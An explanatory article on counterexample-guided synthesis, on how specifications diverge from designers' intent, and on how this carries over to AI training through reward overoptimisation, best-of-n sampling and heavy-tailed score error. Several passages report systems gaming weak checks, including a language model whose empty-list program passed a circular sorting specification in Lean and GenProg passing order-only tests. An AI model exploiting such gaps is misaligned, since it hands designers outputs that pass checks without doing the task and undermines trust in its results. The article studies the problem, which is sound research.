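# Counterexample-guided refinement and the gap between what the checker accepts and what the designer wants

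## How a counterexample loop works and where its goal comes from

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a method by which a computer constructs a program or some other design. One part of the system proposes a design, and another part, the checker, searches for an input on which that design fails. If the checker finds such an input, called a counterexample, it returns it to the proposer, whose next design must handle it. The procedure stops when the checker finds no counterexample. Solar-Lezama (2018), in a set of lecture notes titled *Introduction to Verified Functional Synthesis*, dates the key ideas to a 2006 paper he wrote with four co-authors and the name to another paper from 2008. The same alternation of proposing and checking is used well outside program synthesis, and "counterexample loop" is a convenient name for all of it.

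A design that passes a thorough checker meets the specification, meaning the condition that the checker actually enforces. It may still not meet the intent, meaning what the designer wants, including whatever nobody wrote down. Engineers call checking a design against the specification verification, and checking it against the intent validation. The specification and the intent can differ even for a routine as familiar as sorting a list. They can also differ in the training of AI models, where an automatic check is often used as a substitute for what people want.

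### The steps of the loop

Course notes from the University of Washington use a very small problem: find a constant c such that c · x = x + x for every whole number x. Nobody can try every x. The loop therefore keeps a short list of test inputs, empty at the start, and proceeds like this:

1. Propose a c that satisfies the equation for every x on the list. While the list is empty anything will do, say c = 0.
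2. Search for any x at all on which this c fails. Here x = 1 is one, since the left side gives 0 and the right side gives 2.
3. Put that x on the list and return to step 1. With x = 1 on the list, only c = 2 fits.
4. Stop when step 2 finds no failing x, in which case the candidate is the answer, or when step 1 finds no candidate that fits the list, in which case the space of designs contains no answer.

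In step 2, an automated solver treats x as an unknown, negates the requirement, and looks for a value that makes the negation true, instead of trying inputs one at a time. If the solver proves that no such value exists, the requirement holds for every x.

The loop may need very few counterexamples. In another example from the Washington notes, it starts with a template for the sign function (which returns −1, 0 or 1 for negative, zero and positive numbers) that can be filled in 243 ways, and two counterexamples, 5 and −3, lead to the right one. As Solar-Lezama explains, a counterexample removes the candidate that failed and every other candidate that would have failed on the same input. Each round removes at least one candidate, as *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) points out, so a loop with finitely many candidates must end.

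In symbols, the loop solves a problem of the form

∃e ∀x φ(x, P_e(x)),

which reads: find a choice e such that, for every input x, the output P_e(x) of the corresponding program satisfies φ. The specification is φ. It enters the problem as a given, and no step of the loop revises it. A person who writes the wrong formula gets a sound solution to that formula. If, in the example above, the programmer asks for *some* c and *some* x that satisfy the equation, the solver returns c = 0 and x = 0, and 0 · 0 does equal 0 + 0. The University of Washington notes describe this as "a correct answer to the wrong question".

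### Sorting a list

*Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a specification language, calls sorting the canonical example for any such language. Everybody knows what it means to sort a list of numbers, but the condition is surprisingly awkward to write down.

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting routine by the condition "the output is in order", meaning that no number is smaller than the one before it. The proposer starts with a very simple program that returns its input unchanged. The checker finds the counterexample [2, 1], which the program returns still out of order. The next candidate returns an empty list for every input. An empty list contains no number smaller than the one before it, so it counts as being in order. The checker finds no counterexample, and the loop ends in success.

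The programmer sees that the result is useless and adds the condition that the output must have the same length as the input. Returning the empty list now fails on [2, 1]. The next candidate returns a list of zeros as long as the input. This output is always in order and has the right length, so the loop ends in success again.

So the programmer also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. An output of zeros now fails on [2, 1], and only a program that sorts can pass, because a collection of numbers has only one sorted order. Programs that meet this specification may differ in method and speed but not in what they return.

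The phrase "the same number of times" is easy to leave out, and Solar-Lezama shows his students what happens without it. For the input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1], a specification that requires every output element to occur in the input accepts [3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. If it also requires every input element to occur in the output, it still accepts [1, 2, 3, 4, 4], which is missing one 2 and has an extra 4. His final version introduces a permutation, a function that records which output came from which input. He acknowledges that this version is fairly unintuitive.

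All three runs of the programmer's loop ended successfully, and each result met the specification in use at the time. More computing time would not have exposed a fault in the empty list, because the empty list satisfied the first specification. A person who knew what sorting is for found the fault by looking at the output.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by breeding variants and favouring those that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

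The problem remains even when a proof replaces tests, which cover only a few inputs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, had language models write programs along with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met a formal specification. One specification was meant to require sorting a list and removing duplicates. Besides order, it demanded that a number belong to the result exactly when it belongs to the input and occurs once *in the result*. An empty result satisfies this condition because both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every number. The model's program returned the empty list, and the proof checker for the language Lean accepted the proof. The condition is circular because it uses the result to decide what should be in the result. This is easy to miss on a first reading, and unlike "the output is in order", the condition does connect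 the output to the input.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions by hand. They judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.

### Who writes the specification, and how to test it

Solar-Lezama regards the difficulty as unavoidable at some level, at least as long as a synthesizer has to be told what the programmer wants. He proposes letting the programmer state the goal in more than one way. The specification that accepted [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] may be enough if the programmer also supplies one worked example containing a repeated number. The programmer still has to think of repeated numbers, but giving an example is easier than defining a permutation.

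Language models can now draft the specification as well. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write formal specifications for 581 programming-contest problems stated in ordinary English. The researchers ran the specifications against the contest's tests and against inputs that competitors had devised to break faulty solutions. The strongest model succeeded on 77.8% of the problems and the other frontier models on 51.1% to 57.8%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could write correct programs for. The omissions can resemble those in the sorting example. *VerusEval* (2026) describes a generated specification for a routine that should pick a shortest list from a collection. The specification requires the result to have the minimum length but does not require it to come from the collection.

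Some of these faults can be detected without knowing the designer's intent. *DafnyCert* (2026) treats a specification as weak when two programs both satisfy it but return different outputs for the same input. "The output is in order" is weak by this test, since a program that returns an empty list and one that returns a row of zeros both satisfy it. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a check that rejects proved specifications with no clause relating an output to a condition on the input. That check would catch a specification that requires only order, but not one that also requires the output to be the same length as the input, which the row of zeros can still satisfy.

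Neither criterion shows whether the specification is right. "The output is the empty list" permits exactly one output for every input, so it is as strong as possible by the *DafnyCert* measure, but it is useless as a specification of sorting. A good specification may also allow more than one output, as when two routes on a map tie for shortest and either will do.

### Gaps and over-restriction

A checker can accept a design that the designer doesn't want, which is a gap (a false accept), or reject one that the designer does want, which is over-restriction (a false reject). Accepting the empty list is an example of a gap. A specification that required strictly increasing output would be over-restrictive, because no correct sorting of [2, 2] could satisfy it.

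Plain words help here because papers use the technical terms in conflicting ways. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" if everything it accepts is acceptable under the informal description. *SpecRL* (2026) calls a specification "sound" if it accepts everything the program can do, which is nearly the reverse.

Specifications usually have an input condition, which defines when the program must work, and an output condition, which defines what it must produce. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible faults with a search routine that takes a sorted list and a number. It should return the number's first position, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. Their four faulty specifications have the following effects on the program being checked.

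| Faulty condition | Effect on which programs pass |
|---|---|
| Output may be any position that holds the number | Gap: for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], a program that returns 3 passes, though the first 20 is at position 1 |
| Output must be a position in the list | Over-restriction: a correct program fails when the number is absent, since the condition leaves no room for −1 |
| Input list must be strictly increasing | Gap: the guarantee does not cover lists with repeated numbers, so a program may return anything for them |
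| Input list may be in any order | Over-restriction: binary search depends on sorted input and fails without it |

Tightening an input condition thus lets more bad programs through, the opposite of tightening an output condition. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a model-written specification with faults in both conditions. The routine it specifies should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. The output condition accepts any capital for a lowercase letter, so a program could turn "a" into "Q". The input condition excludes valid inputs such as "+", so a program could do anything with them. Fixing the specification requires tightening the output condition and loosening the input condition. The verifier had accepted the faulty specification, and it would also accept one that requires nothing.

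A single checker can also make both errors. *VERINA* (2025) reports an output condition that OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote without accounting for the case n = 0. The condition accepts incorrect outputs and rejects valid ones.

Over-restriction is usually the easier error to notice, because a good design fails or the loop reports that no design exists, and somebody investigates. If the proposer instead finds a bad design that the checker accepts, the loop reports success.

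### The counterpart in AI training

Language model training resembles this loop. The model's outputs are the candidates, and an automatic grader, meaning anything that assigns a score, acts as the checker. The grader may be a suite of tests that runs the model's code, a reward model (a network trained on human or simulated preferences to score outputs), or a learned judge (a language model asked to grade outputs, often against a written rubric).

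In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two outputs they prefer. Developers train a reward model to give the preferred output the higher score, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check of correctness, such as running unit tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known one. The check usually follows fixed rules, though *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that a model can also do the comparing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an objective that amounts to maximising

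E[verify(y, y\*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is the model's output and y\* is the reference answer, so the first term is the average score from the check. The second term is a penalty, with weight β, that grows as the trained model π moves away from π_ref, the model it started from. Training of either kind shifts probability towards outputs that score well, whereas a counterexample eliminates candidates outright.

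Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when a score stands in for a goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. A University of Cambridge page on the law's history credits Marilyn Strathern with the more general version, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the law to overoptimisation, in which people use a metric that can improve a system but push it so far that further gains in the metric bring no benefit or do harm.

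Writers on verifiable rewards disagree about how far the law applies to these rewards. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) holds that they avoid the gaming of a proxy because a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also counts the absence of a flawed reward model as the method's chief advantage, but notes that wrong outputs can still pass the check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that even where a check exists, it usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. The empty list that passed in Lean supports the more guarded view. The model was responding to a prompt, not being trained, but a training run with the same check would have rewarded the same answer. The proof checker correctly accepted a valid proof, but the theorem it proved was about something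 other than sorting.

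## What the termination theorem guarantees and what it assumes

The proof that a counterexample loop over finitely many designs must end, and that any design it accepts meets the specification, takes only a few lines. With the set of available designs written in, the problem that the loop solves becomes

∃P ∈ C ∀x φ(x, P),

where C is the candidate class, the set of designs that the proposer can offer, and φ(x, P) means that P meets the specification on input x.

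The method comes from SKETCH, a programming language that Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues presented in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* in 2006. A SKETCH programmer writes a slow, obvious version of a routine as the specification, and a fast version with holes, written ??, where the programmer doesn't know which constants to use. The loop looks for constants that make the two versions agree on every input.

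One example in the paper finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word and marks its position with a 1, so 1010 0111 gives 0000 1000. The slow version scans the bits in turn. The sketch of the fast version is ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), where ~ flips every bit and & keeps a 1 only where both sides have one. The loop replaces the first ?? with 0 and the second with 1. φ(x, P) means "P gives the same output as the slow version on x", so a mistake in the slow version would reappear in the fast one.

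### The proof for a finite class

Suppose C contains N candidates, and every step of the loop takes finite time. The proof needs three conditions:

- The proposer offers only candidates that satisfy φ on every counterexample so far, and gives up only when C contains no such candidate.
- When the checker rejects a candidate P, it returns an input x on which φ(x, P) is false.
- When the checker accepts P, φ(x, P) is true for every x.

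Suppose the checker rejects P and returns x. Because P fails on x and x stays on the list, the proposer can never offer P again. Each rejection therefore eliminates at least one of the N candidates in C, so the loop needs at most N checks. If the loop ends with an acceptance, the accepted candidate is a solution by the third condition. If it ends because the proposer has no candidates left, every candidate in C fails on some input on the list, so C contains no solution.

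Solar-Lezama and colleagues count inputs instead of candidates. Each new candidate already satisfies φ on every listed input, so any counterexample to it must be a new input. An m-bit input has only 2^m possible values, and once all of them are on the list, the next candidate needs no check.

Real runs can stay far below these limits. For the encryption standard AES, SKETCH had to fill in lookup tables with 32,768 unknown bits, which gives 2^32,768 candidates, yet it needed 655 rounds. Some problems do reach the limit. Solar-Lezama asks his students to find a constant c such that x ≠ y + c for all x and y. No constant works, but each counterexample (x, y) rules out only one, c = x − y. With 8-bit numbers that wrap around, there are 256 constants, and the loop needs 256 checks to establish that they all fail.

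The proof does not refer to the designer's intent, so it would still hold for a φ that nobody wanted. That intent can affect the result only through φ and C.

An acceptance is reliable only if the third condition holds. A report that no solution exists doesn't need that condition. It depends only on the inputs already on the list, so it is reliable, as a statement about φ and C, even when the checker sometimes misses failures.

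Termination depends on the proposer and the checker applying the same φ. If φ is a flaky test, which passes or fails at random, the checker may reject P on x, and the proposer may then rerun the test, get a pass and offer P again, perhaps forever. A related problem arises in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021), which lets the loop query black boxes, programs that it can run but not inspect. In the most general version of the framework, a later query can add a constraint that overturns an earlier success. A restricted version avoids this by requiring a black box to always give the same output for the same input and not letting it add requirements of its own.

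### Jha and Seshia's theory of the loop

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) treats a program as the set of its behaviours, such as its input-output pairs. A specification is a set of correct programs from the candidate class. It is complete if it contains one program and partial if it contains several. The proposer has no direct access to the specification and can only query the checker, which the paper calls an oracle. The paper assumes that the oracle is sound, meaning it gives "a correct response to every query it receives". Correctness here is relative to the specification, and the framework has no term for the designer's intent.

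Most of the analysis concerns specifications that list permitted behaviours. The checker accepts any program whose behaviours all appear on the list, even one that exhibits hardly any of them. Jha and Seshia note that positive examples, which are behaviours the program must include, usually rule out such "uninteresting" solutions. Their model supplies an endless stream of these examples that eventually covers the whole target, but a designer who has only a checker does not have them.

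When the candidate class is infinite, the loop may never stop. The task x ≠ y + c is an example when the numbers are unbounded. Every constant fails on some pair, so the checker never accepts. Any finite list of pairs still leaves some constant that fits, so the proposer never runs out of candidates. For infinite classes, Jha and Seshia require only that the loop eventually settle on a correct program. The loop need not detect when this has happened, so an observer may not know when to stop it.

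*Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) shows that if the loop can learn a class of programs from minimal counterexamples, it can also learn that class from arbitrary ones. In the paper's example, a program must learn the boundaries of a rectangle from points on a grid, and the minimal counterexample is the wrongly included point nearest the centre. Four such points, for example (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), can mark out the rectangle. Arbitrary counterexamples suffice because the proposer can find the minimal one itself. After receiving any counterexample, it submits trial programs with a single behaviour each, in order of size, and the first one that the checker rejects gives the minimal counterexample.

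Jha and Seshia use a measure called the teaching dimension to study how many examples the loop needs when the class of programs is finite. Each program in the class has a shortest list of labelled examples that fits it and no other program in the class. The teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these lists. For example, a class might contain one program that accepts nothing and n others that each accept a different number. The example "7 is accepted" identifies the program that accepts only 7, but identifying the program that accepts nothing takes n examples, one for each number. The teaching dimension is therefore n, one less than the number of programs, which is the maximum for any class of that size.

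Jha and Seshia's theorem gives the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of examples when the specification is complete. Their proof requires the examples alone to identify the target, so it leaves out what the proposer learns from an acceptance, which can matter a great deal. In the class just described, suppose the proposer first offers the program that accepts nothing, and the checker looks for any difference from the target. Either the checker accepts this program, or its counterexample is the one number that the target accepts. The proposer therefore needs at most one counterexample, however large n is.

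The theorem doesn't cover partial specifications, where the checker accepts any program the specification permits and the loop can stop before its examples have ruled out all but one. The length of a run therefore doesn't indicate whether the result fits the designer's intent.

### When the accepted designs differ from the intended ones

Whether the designer wants the returned design depends on how the designs in C that the checker accepts compare with the designs in C that satisfy the designer's intent. For example, suppose the loop must choose how long the green light at a pedestrian crossing lasts, in whole seconds from 1 to 60. A counterexample is a pedestrian who is still on the road when the light changes. The road is 16 metres wide and the slowest pedestrian walks at 0.8 metres per second, so that pedestrian needs 20 seconds to cross. A green light of more than 30 seconds causes a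 traffic jam, so the designer would be happy with anything from 20 to 30 seconds.

| Specification | Accepted times | Relation to the intended times | What the loop returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct width and speed, limit of 30 seconds | 20–30 | Equal | A good time |
| Same, but without the limit | 20–60 | Larger | A good time or a traffic jam |
| Slowest speed set too low, at 0.64 m/s, with the limit | 25–30 | Smaller | A good time, though 20–24 would also have served |
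| Speed of 0.64 m/s, without the limit | 25–60 | Overlapping | A good time or a traffic jam, and never 20–24 |
| Width entered as 32 metres, without the limit | 40–60 | Disjoint | Always a traffic jam |
| Width entered as 32 metres, with the limit | None | Empty | "No solution exists", which is false |

The checker works correctly in every row. When it accepts only some of what the designer wants, the designer loses good options but never receives a bad one, so over-restriction can be harmless until nothing is accepted. That happens in the last row, where the report that no solution exists is correct for the specification even though some solution would satisfy the designer.

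If the two sets are disjoint, no change to the proposer can help. The same is true when the candidate class contains no good design but the specification accepts a bad one. If the designer had offered the loop only times from 31 to 60 seconds, "no solution exists" would have been the useful answer, but the loop could not have given that answer with a specification that omitted the limit.

A report of failure also depends on the candidate class. Solar-Lezama and colleagues call a sketch "buggy" if no choice of constants makes it agree with the specification. The label implies that the sketch is at fault, although an error in the specification could produce the same report. In some cases, their system starts with a narrow range of values for each hole and tries a wider range if the search fails, so the first failure may mean only that the range was too small.

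### How the search order chooses among accepted designs

When the checker accepts more than one design, the theorem doesn't determine which one the loop returns. Suppose the specification sets no upper limit on the crossing time, so that 20 to 60 seconds all pass. A proposer that tries short times first offers 1 second, receives the slowest pedestrian as a counterexample, then offers 20 seconds and succeeds. A proposer that tries long times first offers 60 seconds and succeeds at once. Both runs use the same specification and checker, and both satisfy the theorem, but only the first gives the designer a usable crossing. Jha and Seshia list the effect of different search strategies among the questions they have not analysed.

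Often the choice does no harm. To count the 1s in a 16-bit word, SKETCH produced a routine that shifts the word by 1, 2, 8 and 4 places, where the textbook version shifts by 1, 2, 4 and 8. Solar-Lezama and colleagues report that the unusual order works equally well.

Even a complete specification can leave speed open, as it does for sorting. In the AES experiment, the slow version and the synthesised one agreed on every input, so the specification did not distinguish them, but 50,000 encryptions took about 19.9 seconds with the slow version and about 0.02 seconds with the synthesised one. The synthesised version was fast because the programmers had sketched a program built on table lookups, which limited the candidates to programs of that form. A designer can thus shape the result through the choice of candidates as well as through the specification, though the loop doesn't check whether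 the candidates suit what the designer wants.

### A wrong specification and an incomplete check

So far we have assumed that the checker enforces its written specification on every input, but many checkers don't. In their course slides, Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye describe the loop as returning a program that satisfies φ on all "(usually bounded)" inputs. A bounded check covers inputs up to a certain size, and a sampled check covers a selection of them. Both enforce a weaker condition than the written specification, so the loop can return a design that the specification rules out.

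SKETCH handles only programs with inputs of limited size. It completed and verified a version of Karatsuba's method for multiplying large numbers, but only for 12-bit numbers. Solar-Lezama and colleagues state that the resulting program is correct for every size, but they leave it to the programmer to establish this because their system "can only make claims about the finite version".

Sampling can fail on very simple problems. Suppose the task is to find a constant c such that x ≠ y + c for all 8-bit x and y. No constant satisfies this, because each one fails on 256 of the 65,536 possible pairs. But a checker that tries 100 random pairs has about a 68% chance of missing all the failures, so the loop will probably accept the first constant it tries, even though the specification is right.

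Jha and Seshia prove that a fixed bound on the size of counterexamples makes the loop strictly weaker. For example, suppose the target is either "all whole numbers" or "the whole numbers up to i", for some unknown i, and the checker reports only counterexamples below 1,000. The proposer offers "all whole numbers". If i is 5,000, the first error occurs at 5,001 and the checker doesn't report it. Any finite set of positive examples also fits "all whole numbers", so the loop cannot detect the error, even with more memory or a cleverer proposer.

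A checker that can miss counterexamples can still satisfy the assumption of a sound oracle. Jha and Seshia distinguish asking the checker whether a candidate is correct from asking it only for a counterexample, if it can find one. They model the loop with the second query, to which "none found" is a truthful answer even when the candidate is wrong. Solar-Lezama, by contrast, calls bounded model checking, which searches for failures up to a fixed length, "unsound but complete".

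The loop can end with a bad design and no counterexample either because the specification is wrong or because the checking was incomplete. To tell which, one can evaluate the written specification directly on an input where the design misbehaves. If the design violates the specification on that input, the checker missed a failure that a larger bound, more samples or a proof could have caught. If the design satisfies it, more checking would have made no difference.

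At the crossing, a checker that tries only pedestrians who walk at 1 metre per second or faster will accept a 16-second light. Adding the slowest pedestrian exposes the fault. A checker without the 30-second limit will accept a 60-second light, and adding more pedestrians cannot produce a counterexample because every pedestrian gets across in time.

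## Why stronger search against a fixed checker finds more of its gaps

A gap in the checker does no harm until the proposer finds it. If the checker wrongly accepts one design in several hundred, a proposer that makes one attempt will probably miss the gap, but one that makes a thousand may well hit it. Because the loop stops at the first design that passes, it then returns the wrongly accepted design as its answer.

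### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a system makes independent attempts at a task and returns the first one the checker accepts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and ε the chance that the checker accepts a wrong attempt. Assume for now that right attempts always pass. Each attempt then produces a right answer with probability p, a gap with probability f = (1 − p)ε, and a rejection otherwise.

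To return a gap on try k, the system must first collect k − 1 rejections, so the probability is (1 − f − p)^(k−1) · f. Adding this up over n tries gives the chance of having returned a gap:

f/(f + p) · (1 − (1 − f − p)^n).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the matching formula for right answers. The formula also holds when the system makes all n attempts first and then picks at random among those that passed.

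The table uses a checker that accepts one wrong attempt in 200 (ε = 0.005). On the hard task, one attempt in 10,000 is right, and on the easy task, one in two is.

| Task | Tries | Returns a gap | Returns a right answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (p = 0.0001) | 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| Hard | 100 | 39% | 0.8% | 60% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 97% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Easy (p = 0.5) | 1 | 0.25% | 50% | 49.75% |
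| Easy | 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% |

The factor f/(f + p) is the share of gaps among accepted attempts, and it doesn't depend on n. On the hard task, an accepted attempt has a 98% chance of being a gap, whether it is the first try or the thousandth. More tries only make it less likely that the system returns nothing, which would not mislead anyone. On the easy task, the same checker is nearly harmless because a right answer almost always turns up before a gap does. The danger depends on how rare right solutions are relative to gaps. With this checker, gaps outnumber right answers when fewer than about one attempt in 200 is right.

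Over-restriction makes the system more likely to find any gaps in the checker, because each right answer that the checker rejects gives the system another chance to find one. If the checker rejects half of the right attempts on the easy task, the ceiling on gaps roughly doubles, to 1%.

A system usually faces a mixture of tasks and doesn't know which are hard. If half are like the easy task and half like the hard one, the share of accepted answers that are gaps rises from about 1.5% with one try per task to about 49% with 1,000 tries. The system solves the easy tasks within a few tries, and nearly everything it accepts after that comes from the hard ones.

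Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this on programming problems. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. The share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts. Weaker models produced more false accepts, so some weak models could not match one attempt by a strong model even with unlimited retries.

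Their analysis also assigns a penalty to each gap, measured relative to the value of a right answer. On a single task with known odds, the best policy is to keep trying if p exceeds f times the penalty, and otherwise never to start. With mixed tasks, it is best to stop after a certain number of tries, because every rejection is evidence that the task is a hard one. If the penalty is four times the value of a right answer, the best number of tries for the half-and-half mixture above is five. Stroebl and colleagues found an optimum of five or fewer at the same penalty for all four models they examined.

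Checking each answer several times may not help. Suppose the checker is a learned judge, and an answer passes only if at least two of three calls accept it. A wrong answer that fools a single call 10% of the time passes the vote 2.8% of the time, but one that fools a single call 60% of the time passes 64.8% of the time. Iyengar shows that, given enough attempts, voting lowers the share of right answers among accepted ones if it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than correct accepts. Real judges met this condition on the MATH-500 benchmark but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

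The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A proposer that learns from rejections changes both p and f, and the formula doesn't determine which grows faster.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Many checkers return a score, and the system keeps the output that scores highest. Write the score as

proxy = true value + error.

Manheim and Garrabrant list four ways in which pursuing the proxy can fail to serve the goal, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that recruits by height alone. The same team can serve for all four:

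- In the regressional effect, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. The tallest candidate is probably a good player, but less outstanding at basketball than in height.
- In the extremal effect, the relationship itself changes at extreme values. People of record height often have growth disorders that make it hard to run.
- In the causal effect, somebody changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. Thicker soles make players taller and no better.
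- In the adversarial effect, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. Candidates who know the rule may lie about their height.

Search strengthens the first two effects directly. In the regressional case, a high score is evidence of both high value and high error. If value and error are independent, follow the same bell curve and average zero, an output that scores 4 has an expected value of 2 and an expected error of 2. Selecting for high scores still raises expected value, but only by half as much as the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to beat, since one can discount the score by Bayes' rule. In this example, that means halving every score, which corrects the estimates but doesn't change which output ranks first.

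The extremal effect can reverse the benefit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three outputs:

| Output | Chance | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks informative in ordinary use because it ranks A above B, and C hardly ever appears. In best-of-n, the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The average true value starts at 0.743 and rises to 0.844 at n = 4, because the system mostly avoids B. It then declines as C turns up more often, falling below its starting point from n = 19 and eventually approaching 0.4. The average score keeps rising throughout. Experiments with learned rewards have produced similar curves.

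### Measuring how far a search has moved

To compare best-of-n with training, researchers measure how far each moves the model from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces output x with probability Q(x) and the new one with probability P(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models behave identically. A model that drops half of its equally likely outputs and spreads itself evenly over the rest has moved by log 2, or about 0.69.

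For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 0.64 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in sampling adds little more than 2. Many papers treated the expression as the exact divergence until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is accurate when every output is so unlikely that the system rarely draws the same one twice. With two equally likely outputs, however, the divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n becomes. A pass/fail checker also limits the divergence, because extra samples change nothing once one has passed. On the hard task above, retrying can produce a divergence of at most about 5.3.

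The penalty β · KL in reinforcement learning uses the same divergence. Developers use it to keep the model close to its starting point, where they hope the score is still reliable. Whether this works depends on how often the checker makes very large errors.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws have heavy tails, unlike bell curves, whose tails are light.

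Suppose an output's score is its value plus an error, and the two are independent and each follow a standard bell curve. If an output scores 10, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. Very high scores therefore come with high value. Suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³, while value still follows the bell curve. An error above 10 then has a chance of 1 in 1,000, while a value above 5 has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. Almost every output that scores above 10 does so because of error alone, and its value is no better than that of an output picked at random.

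*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns. If the error is independent of value and its tail falls faster than any exponential, selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected value without limit, as long as value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value returns to its baseline. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that, in the cases studied, optimisation stays useful when value has a heavier tail than the error.

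A KL penalty gives the same good result for light tails. As developers relax the penalty, the best model under it reaches any level of value, provided value is unbounded and independent of the error. With a heavy tail, the penalty can fail entirely. Suppose a fraction x⁻³ of the original model's outputs score above x, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model copies the original 99% of the time and produces one of those rare outputs the other 1% of the time. Its average score rises by about 15, and its divergence from the original is only about 0.15. If it instead produces outputs that score above a million, one time in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence drops to about 0.0003. The model's average value hardly changes, because it behaves almost exactly as before, but its average score is much higher. If the fraction above x were e⁻ˣ, the same rise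 in average score would require a divergence of about 15, however high the rare outputs scored.

This proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under the ordinary penalty the score and the divergence will more likely both grow, so value could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence to a fixed limit, where they expect value to end up near the baseline. A bounded score rules out the manoeuvre, but it can misstate the goal. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid very large losses.

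When they examined two openly available reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test with random text was ambiguous. Light tails leave the overoptimisation found in experiments unexplained, so they suspect that error and value depend on each other. In one of their examples, only outputs with values between −1 and 1 have any error, and that error follows a bell curve centred on zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these outputs. Their paper gives the resulting average value as 0, but it actually approaches 1, because outputs with values near 1 need the least error to reach a high score. It still cannot grow beyond 1. A light tail and an unbiased score are therefore not enough to rule out overoptimisation without independence.

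Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the dependence between value and error more systematically. When the two have a joint normal distribution and value varies more than error, expected value rises linearly and without limit as the score increases, whatever their correlation. The extremal effect therefore cannot occur under these assumptions.

Their other case is much worse. Value averages 1, the error has a heavy tail, and outputs of high value tend to have small errors, so selecting for a high score selects for low value. With one choice of settings, the average value is about 0.14 among outputs that score above 10 and about 0.0025 among those above 20. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a strong Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation does harm, whereas in a weak one it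 is merely useless. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the decline faster in this example, because a large error then requires an even lower value.

A different penalty can block the low-divergence manoeuvre. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a very rare output common much more heavily. For the model that produces one-in-a-billion outputs 1% of the time, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5, compared with 0.15 under KL. Moving to even rarer outputs now raises the penalty instead of lowering it.

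Zhang and colleagues also bound how fast the score can grow under best-of-n. Best-of-100 can make an output at most 100 times as likely as before, whereas the model in the example made some outputs ten million times as likely. Their guarantees cover a range of heavy tails, but not power laws as heavy as the one in the example. The guarantees limit score inflation, but that doesn't by itself make value rise. With heavy-tailed independent error, value under best-of-n still falls back towards the baseline when n is very large.

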